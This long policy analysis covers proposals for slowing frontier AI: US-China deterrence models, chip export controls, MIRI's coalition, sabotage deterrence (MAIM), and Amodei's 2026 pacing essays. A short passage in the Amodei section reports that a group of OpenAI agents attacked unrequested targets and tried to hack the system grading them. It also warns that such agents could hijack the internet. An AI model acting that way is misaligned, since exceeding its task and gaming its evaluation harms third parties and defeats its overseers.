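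Davidson's alternative to Plan A is a milder version that freezes the stock of chips but lets methods improve slowly. Forethought leans towards starting this way, because governments could add chips later if needed but would struggle to get rid of chips their economies had come to depend on. Its main reservation is that making AI more capable through better methods is probably less safe than doing so with more chips, and methods are also easier to steal. Plan A already has a tool that could limit compute more tightly. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's interview, countries would limit economic growth by capping compute and trading the allowances.

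### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan calls the numbers illustrative and notes that no evidence supports any particular value for survival or control. The result that growing compute shortens the response window is much firmer than the 18.9-month estimate, which depends heavily on how dangerous the governments think a race would be.

In the simulations, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the main example. If governments believed that, a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather wait than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. The leader's threat to restart the race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent risk, a pause is worth less, and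 at the normal monitoring cost the agreement lasts about three days.

Deterrence also gives a country limited protection against a rival that cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, such a rival would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either side would pay for. This would not reassure someone who raises the China objection because they expect Beijing to cheat whatever its incentives.

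However, a successful breakout may matter less than the model assumes. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen position. But the leader then restarts with far more research capacity and still reaches 1 on the scale first, in month 39.6. The response window is therefore crucial only if a country can use a temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling its rival's data centers.

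Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that both governments believe the inspectors' findings. Even then, if each government expected the other to cheat, both would race after signing.

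## Ways to bring China in or proceed without it

Inspections and response windows matter only once China has signed. MIRI's treaty and Plan A both depend on China's leaders fearing AI enough to want a deal. Other writers have looked for ways to get China to sign without that fear, or to hold back Chinese AI if it doesn't sign. They propose threatening China's access to what it needs for AI, building a coalition that puts nonmembers at a disadvantage, or threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence.

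### Trading throttling for pacing

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib at first stressed what the United States and China could gain by cooperating. In March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the best American reasoning models, their article *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* argued against racing. A month later, they proposed in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that both governments back a single laboratory.

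By October 2026, Goldstein and Salib had added a threat to their proposal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The subtitle describes the bargain as trading throttling for pacing, which presumably means that both countries would slow down and the United States would also refrain from choking off China's AI industry. Compute is the obvious thing to throttle, since American companies and their allies control most of the supply.

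The two-country example shows why the terms of the deal matter as much as the threat. At the lower risks, evenly matched countries each get −3 from a race. Suppose throttling lowers China's chance of winning, and both governments know it.

| China's chance of winning | Value of a race to China | Value of a race to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3 | −3 |
| 40% | −4.6 | −1.4 |
| 30% | −6.2 | 0.2 |
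| 20% | −7.8 | 1.8 |

A joint halt is worth 0 to the United States. If it freezes the American lead and leaves China 6 points worse off, China prefers it to a race only when its chance of winning is below about 31 percent. In that range the United States does better by racing, so no amount of throttling produces a deal. If the terms let China catch up somewhat, and the halt leaves it only 3 points worse off, both countries gain from signing whenever China's chance of winning is between 31 and 50 percent. Goldstein and Salib are therefore right that permanent second place is the obstacle, and a threat works only alongside better terms. At the higher risks, both governments prefer either version of the halt to a race, whatever their chances of winning.

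Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how far the United States could limit China's access to compute. The research firm compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington would stop smuggling, restrict the renting of American compute, and withdraw licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip, which would double the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12. Under a looser policy, Chinese companies would rent American compute through the big American cloud providers. By 2030, the size of the advantage would depend largely on how fast China's own chip production grew.

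| American policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rented compute | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Assuming the same American compute in every case, strict enforcement would reduce China's compute in 2030 by about 70 percent if its domestic chip production grows slowly, but by only 40 percent if it grows quickly. The threat of throttling therefore weakens as Chinese chipmakers improve, so the United States would do better to use it early.

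### What China can make for itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated a similar share for 2026, using assumptions it considered very generous to Huawei, and expected the share to fall to 2 percent in 2027.

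China is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. It has less trouble making the processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Under SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast, Huawei's AI processors would need at most 20,000. Epoch AI calculates how many finished chips each source of memory could support in 2026.

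| Source of memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory in place of HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

A third of these chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable HBM supply for 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported at the end of November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

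Huawei has no trouble finding customers for its AI chips. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). In September it moved up the training version of its next chip by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia will also get more computing out of each unit of memory, so Huawei's chips should remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

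Four percent of Nvidia's output is still a lot of compute. At the chip speeds in MIRI's draft treaty, 880,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP, about fifty times the size of GPT-4's, in two weeks. Chips worth 1 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output could finish the same run in less than two months. Huawei's less mature software would make both runs slower in practice. Chip controls can keep China behind an American industry that keeps advancing, but they can't keep China's AI below a fixed level of danger while the United States pauses.

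### Why the same controls make Beijing wary

A threat works only if the other side believes that refusing will bring the punishment and that agreeing will prevent it. Washington has given Beijing reason to doubt both. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and allowed sales of the H200 in December. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw no sign that Trump had received anything from China for the H200. Six weeks earlier, he had won a trade truce from Xi Jinping without offering chips. Beijing thus got better chips without slowing anything down, and has little reason to think it must slow down to get them.

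Washington then tightened the controls in November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. According to Rhodium Group, a new Commerce Department rule stopped Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centers. It also required licenses for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The rule makes the threat of throttling more believable, but it doesn't show that the United States would relax the controls if China agreed to slow down.

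Some Americans want export controls whether or not there is a deal. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many China hawks think the United States can pace its own AI only if China slows at the same time. In their argument, export controls would slow China without its consent, so Washington would have to keep them for as long as the pacing lasts. That conflicts with Goldstein and Salib's bargain, which requires Washington to commit to easing the controls if China signs.

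Chinese suspicion extends beyond chips to safety talks. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television has warned that such talks could be another attempt at containment. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the writer describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow needed over ten years to reach the point of coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

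Thorbecke would keep AI safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither country uses the danger as leverage. This suits her modest goal of letting each side see what the other fears and how it is responding. But slowing frontier AI is a much bigger sacrifice than exchanging information. A government that doesn't yet see the danger would want something in return, and chips are the most valuable thing the United States has to offer.

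Relief from US chip export controls may be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's drive for AI capability because they deepen the dependence that motivates it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the drive for self-reliance long predates the controls, and that Beijing has signaled it will make customers keep using Huawei's chips even when they can buy foreign ones. Both claims can be true, and together they suggest that lifting the controls would not end China's push for self-reliance. A later US president could cut off the supply again, and a domestic chip industry protects China against that.

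China would also be less likely to keep an agreement it signed under pressure. Another Council on Foreign Relations article, which favors pressure alongside talks, rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep serious AI safety commitments as low. A government that signed only to escape pressure would have more reason to cheat than one that signed because it feared AI, so the United States would need better inspections.

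### A coalition that starts without every country

The MIRI Technical Governance Team says that if some countries refuse, a coalition could start without them, make AI development hard for outsiders, and make joining attractive.

The coalition would start from the draft treaty's limits on selling chips and chip-making machines to outsiders. South Korean and American companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so members could cut off that supply too. Monitoring of members' data centers would cover remote users, which would prevent outsiders from renting the chips they couldn't buy. The outsiders' existing chips would gradually lose their value as they wore out and became obsolete.

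The coalition would also try to keep expertise from leaving. MIRI worries that even a few leading researchers could make a big difference to a project outside the coalition. The draft treaty's research ban would therefore apply to members' citizens wherever they went, and members would pay former AI developers to do safer research.

Besides supervised access to AI, poorer members would get help from richer ones with the cost of monitoring. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-members. Otherwise, companies in non-member countries could skip the safety rules and undercut their competitors in member countries, who would then lobby their governments not to take part.

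These measures would probably work on most countries, but MIRI does not offer a way to proceed without China. It expects the United States and China to join early, and calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips do so. Hardly anyone outside the coalition could make competitive hardware if China joined. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would be enforcing export controls much like today's, and the largest country outside the coalition would have its own chip designers, factories and AI companies.

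If the members halted without China, it would become the leading developer within a year or so. Going by Gan's model, tighter chip controls would delay this only a little. The rewards for joining would also appeal least to China, which can do more for itself than any other outsider.

A coalition could still be a useful first stage if the halt came later. MIRI recommends a phased start, with transparency and verification before the full commitments. American allies could register their chips, open their data centers to inspection and agree on trade rules, while their companies kept developing AI until China joined. This would preserve the lead over China and give Beijing a working system to examine, but the danger would remain for as long as China stayed out.

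### Threatening to sabotage each other's projects

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which can start without a treaty. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival's AI project that might give that rival complete dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that states would attack such projects anyway and that open warnings and agreed steps would make the situation safer.

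*Superintelligence Strategy* sets its main red line at an "intelligence recursion", fully automated AI research of the kind that Plan A would ban. A country that saw a rival crossing it might begin with covert sabotage and, if that failed, escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a country threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. It therefore doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

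#### Seeing the danger in time

Critics doubt that either government could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that progress in a rival's laboratories is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond.

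Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies, and that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also say that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it supports choosing MAIM only over an uncontrolled race, not over a treaty with inspectors.

#### Where the line is

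*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists unclear red lines among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. MIRI fears that a country could approach a red line in steps too small to justify an attack. This problem has become more serious since 2025, because AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Rhodium Group describes the automation of AI research as a spectrum with no single threshold.

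Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Governments could also keep telling each other how they would react to particular developments. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a country knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a company can move towards automated research simply by improving its coding tools.

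#### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restart from the last good one. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither managed to stop AI development.

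Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND object that a country that halts under threat of sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well keep racing. In the two-country example, at the lower risks, racing alone is worth 6 points and a joint halt 0. If successful sabotage only puts the country back at 0, racing is worth trying unless the sabotage is certain to succeed. If the attack also does 2 points of other damage, it needs a 75 percent chance of success to deter racing. With 18 points of other damage, 25 percent is enough.

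A country that can't be confident of stopping a project therefore has to threaten much wider harm. MIRI expects this to push MAIM towards attacks on targets unrelated to AI and to increase the risk of war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can help even when it fails to stop a determined rival, because repeated warnings might push the rival towards less dangerous methods and protecting its data centers would divert resources from research. They also reject RAND's description of the threat as coercive, since they regard a bid for total dominance as the original aggression.

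The United States might use the threat of sabotage to hold China back, but the same threat gives it a reason to slow down too. As the leader, it will probably reach the red line first, and China would then have the stronger case for sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States should limit its own pursuit of powerful AI in ways that rivals can see, because a preventive war with a major power would do severe damage even to the winner.

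MIRI suggests moving the red line back to chip factories or large concentrations of compute. Outsiders can observe these long before anyone automates research, which would make detection easier and leave more time to respond. But it would also mean threatening ordinary data centers, which China would find much harder to accept than a ban on a few extreme projects.

### If China still refuses

Under Goldstein and Salib's approach, Washington would carry out the threat and tighten the controls. Both countries would keep developing AI, but China would do so more slowly, which would give the United States room to slow its own companies. If the speed of research varies with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the cuts in Rhodium Group's scenarios would slow China's own research in 2030 by 23 to 46 percent. The United States could slow down by the same proportion without losing ground in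 research. China would also copy less if American progress slowed. Tighter controls might therefore let the United States slow down considerably, but a full American halt would still let China catch up.

MIRI's coalition has a harder choice, because its purpose is to stop superintelligence everywhere. If the members have not yet halted, they can postpone the halt and keep racing. If they have already halted, they must either restart or use the treaty's enforcement article, which permits attacks on a non-member's data centers. Attacking China's data centers would amount to MAIM with more countries on one side.

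MAIM doesn't require China to sign anything, so a Chinese refusal matters less. It does require an American president willing to attack a nuclear power's data centers on uncertain evidence, and Chinese leaders who believe the president would do it. This is as doubtful as it was for the strikes in MIRI's draft treaty. Slowing American development behind strict chip controls is less dangerous and requires no other country's consent. But it would give the United States a few years at most if Chinese memory makers meet their targets, and it would confirm Beijing's belief that talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back.

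## The AI company heads who called for slower development in 2026

If China refuses every halt, the United States could still slow down without stopping. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed this on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and several of his rivals agreed within days. Under pacing, companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

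Amodei gave two reasons for writing when he did. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

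He thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying alignment on the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a lot from them. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of capability.

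### Three steps

The first step is for each frontier company to let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

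In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects them to need government support, because competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. The companies would also need to decide what to limit. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists several candidates, including what a model can do, how a company allocates its compute, and how it splits its resources between serving customers and developing new systems. Leicht adds that if even one major developer refused, the danger would be almost as great as before.

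The third step is coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable. Until it succeeds, China limits the other two steps. Bauschard explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. American companies could use that lead to work on safety, but once it was gone they would have to speed up again or fall behind.

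### Four levels of agreement with China

Amodei sets out four levels of international agreement, from the easiest to the hardest.

1. Governments ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. They agree to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
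4. They agree to full pacing, or to a pause.

The order roughly follows how much each government would have to give up. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so each would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on helping terrorists get them. Compliance would be hard to check, but a government would gain little by cheating. Testing before release could delay a product and might reveal something about it, though companies could still develop new models as fast as they liked. A speed limit would affect the competition itself, and a pause would stop it. For either of these, each government would want strong evidence that the other was complying.

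Amodei argues that a speed limit that slows development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which left each side with enough to deter the other but meant a war would have done less damage.

Whether the United States would give up only a small advantage by slowing down depends on how one measures its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead. If AI capabilities grow eightfold a year, American AI is 2.8 times as capable as Chinese AI. If both countries slow to a doubling each year, the lead is still six months, but American AI is only 1.4 times as capable. The United States loses a good deal if it wants a decisive advantage, but nothing if it just wants to stay ahead. The smaller gap should also make a speed limit more appealing to Beijing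 than a race, if Beijing expects to stay behind.

The missile comparison is weaker on this point. A country with a few hundred missiles that could survive an attack could deter one with thousands, so a modest difference in numbers did not matter much. Nobody knows whether a country with somewhat weaker AI could deter a stronger one in the same way.

### How Amodei's position on China developed

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down much more than about China. At the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic said that democracies must lead in AI and govern the supply of chips, so that authoritarian countries could not use AI to dominate the world militarily. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. According to Quartz, he also used the essay to support regulation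 that would gain time without freezing progress, and to oppose selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) recalls that he still thought it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop AI, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

In February he discussed the idea of a verified mutual slowdown with The New York Times. In the summer, the month after Anthropic published its essay on an option to pause, he signed a petition by employees of frontier AI companies asking for the tools to pace AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the petition. By September nearly 1,400 people had signed it.

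Amodei's sequel at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But on 6 December he wrote on X that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) describes the condition as a verifiable global freeze.

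The two statements are hard to reconcile. If China also stopped, the worry that authoritarian states would build AI first would mostly disappear. The other two reasons would remain, since a global freeze would still delay the benefits of AI, and would be unnecessary if companies could build it safely at a moderate pace. Amodei may now think the added safety would be worth the delay, which would bring him closer to the campaigners for a conditional pause than his November essay suggests.

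Amodei has consistently wanted to keep export controls. The November essay puts "holding the line" on them in the same step as coordination with China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Amodei answers the China objection by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act.

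Denying China chips makes sense within Amodei's plan, because a longer lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety. It also makes the offer to Beijing worse, because China would be accepting a speed limit while the United States kept withholding chips. Goldstein and Salib think Beijing would never sign a deal that kept it in second place. Amodei's easier levels might still be possible on those terms, since a ban on helping terrorists doesn't affect who is ahead.

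### What the other company heads endorsed

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons. His reply did not commit xAI to any action.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He told employees that OpenAI was considering slower development. The company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, and it put off going public for the year while its safety work continued.

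Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also responded favorably within hours (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed.

The specific promises were mostly about the first step, which a company can take by itself with little harm to its position. No company agreed in September to a definite limit on its speed. The endorsements are still useful evidence that some people inside the industry also want to slow down, but they are weaker evidence about whether the companies would accept a limit that lost them customers.

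### Fourteen days and ninety days

In November, Amodei proposed a more specific limit. The law would require a company to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Companies could still train the next model during the wait, but they would have to use older AI systems to do it. This would give people time to study each new model before it affected its successors.

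His proposed law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would let the government block a model's release or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it immediately. The period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest and began moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

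Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). His estimates are medians, which he considers very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

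The delays add up because each generation of AI reaches the researchers later and so helps less with the next. But Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If the rule covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, companies could argue about what counts as significant. A developer could avoid the wait by improving its model in ten small steps, none of them significant.

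Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei compares it with American companies' leads, which are a few months over each other and rarely more than six to 12 months over China. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both views can be right, because a six-week delay may lose a company a lot of business without delaying AI much.

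Competition also helps to explain why Anthropic waits 14 days and not 90. If it alone held back each new model for three months, an American rival could pass it. Amodei wants a law because it would bind that rival too. The China objection is the same problem on a larger scale, but no authority can bind the United States and China the way a government can bind companies in its own country.

### Commercial motives and other criticisms

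In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first. When the September essay appeared, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which already does much of the testing its competitors would have to adopt, and that Amodei could revise the plan whenever it hindered the company.

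Karpf's most specific criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and fines are heavy. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission have no such legal backing. Many will want jobs at the company if they earn a fraction of what its employees earn, but if the industry pays them well, they depend on the people they are checking. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before Enron collapsed. He would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

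The November essay addresses part of this. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators and let the government block models. He would also let states pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. A company trying only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for that liability. But none of this is law yet, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's own measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

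Amodei also replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done this, but not always. The latest measures are weak evidence either way, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced them. Investors may have thought the measures would cost little or would make regulation less burdensome.

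Motives matter more for judging who gains from the speed limit than for judging the limit. If all companies slow down equally, the leader stays ahead. Anthropic's competitors could therefore make the same complaint as Beijing, that they would be agreeing to stop catching up.

Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese government. This criticism is unfair, because the September essay also warns that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI. Bauschard argues more convincingly that a growing American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and might provoke the conflict that the lead is supposed to prevent. Slowing American development while tightening export controls would do little to ease that fear.

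Lifland objects that Amodei asks for too little. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably can't do it without China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would keep developing during any talks, which protects the American lead but gives Beijing less reason to believe Washington would ever stop.

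### Whether a speed limit is easier to defend than a halt

If China refuses to take part, a modest speed limit has a clear advantage over a halt. By Lifland's figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set the United States back by up to five months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. If China did not slow down, the United States would still be at least four months ahead if it started with a nine-month lead, and roughly level or slightly behind if it started with a four-month lead. But China would probably slow too, because it would have less to copy. The 14-day wait would set the United States back by about a month, so it would keep its lead in either case.

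But every month the limit gives to safety research shortens the lead over China by a month. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. His proposed wait would initially provide less than half a year, and even using up a 12-month lead, the top of his range, would provide only the lower end of what he wants. A limit strict enough to gain two years would have to apply to China as well.

Pacing has another advantage over a halt if one side cheats on an agreed limit, because the honest side keeps making progress. Suppose China is six months behind and secretly returns to full speed. It would catch up in six months if the United States had halted, but would need 12 if the United States were developing at half speed. American companies could also respond faster under pacing, since their researchers and data centers would already be at work.

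However, violations of a waiting period would be harder to detect than violations of a complete halt. Inspectors can confirm a halt by checking that the chips are idle, but during a waiting period the chips are in use, and the company may lawfully use its new model for safety research. Inspectors would have to know what each team was asking the model to do. Evaluators embedded in an American company might find this out. For the rule to work between the United States and China, each government would need people it trusted inside the other country's laboratories.

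In the two-country example with the lower risks, a speed limit leaves some risk but makes the cheater's lead worth less than the 8 points it would be worth under a halt. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2.5 percent while one country cheats, and that if the other country catches the cheater in time, both end up in the race, where each loses 3 points.

| Agreement | Risk if both comply | Value of the lead gained by cheating | Chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating |
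|---|---|---|---|
| Joint halt | 0% | 8 | 67% |
| Speed limit | 1% | 4 | 56% |
| Speed limit | 2% | 4 | 78% |
| Speed limit | 1% | 2 | 20% |
| Speed limit | 2% | 2 | 60% |

In the second row, undetected cheating is worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 points, detected cheating −3 and compliance −1. A speed limit that removes two thirds of the danger of a race therefore needs less inspection than a halt, even if cheating still brings half the lead. A speed limit that removes only a third may need more, because the agreement then benefits a country too little for the threat of its collapse to deter cheating.

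Amodei's case for the speed limit depends on his claim that a modest slowdown would make AI much safer. If he is right, each country would have a lot to lose by cheating and little to gain. If Lifland is right that safety takes many years, a mild limit would leave most of the danger in place, and a strict one would tempt a cheater almost as much as a halt would. Inspectors enforcing a strict limit would have to detect cheating about as reliably as under a halt, but in laboratories that were still working on new models.

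## What Washington and Beijing did in the autumn of 2026

A limit on the pace of AI development strict enough to give safety researchers two more years would have to bind China too. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had two chances to discuss one in the autumn of 2026. Xi began a state visit to Washington eleven days after Amodei's first essay, and Trump went to Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold talks about AI, to open a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither government has published any agreed limit on what it may build.

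### Two summits and a hotline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi meet in China and agree that their governments will hold talks on AI. |
| 20 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposes an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. |
| 23–25 September | During Xi's state visit, the two countries agree on a regular dialogue and an incident channel. |
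| 26 September | Trump says the United States will not put brakes on AI. |
| 29 September | Six American companies sign a voluntary safety accord at the White House. |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department tightens its chip export controls. |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. |

The dialogue was the two governments' second attempt at AI talks. CCTV's *World Weekly* (2026), a program on Chinese state television, reports that they agreed to the first talks in 2023 and first met in Geneva in May 2024. By January 2026 a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was asking them to revive the talks, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. In May, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed that they had agreed to a new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

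Bessent prepared the September deal with a team under Vice Premier He Lifeng. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the alert system. Leaving out the controls probably made a deal easier, but it left Washington little to offer in return for restraint.

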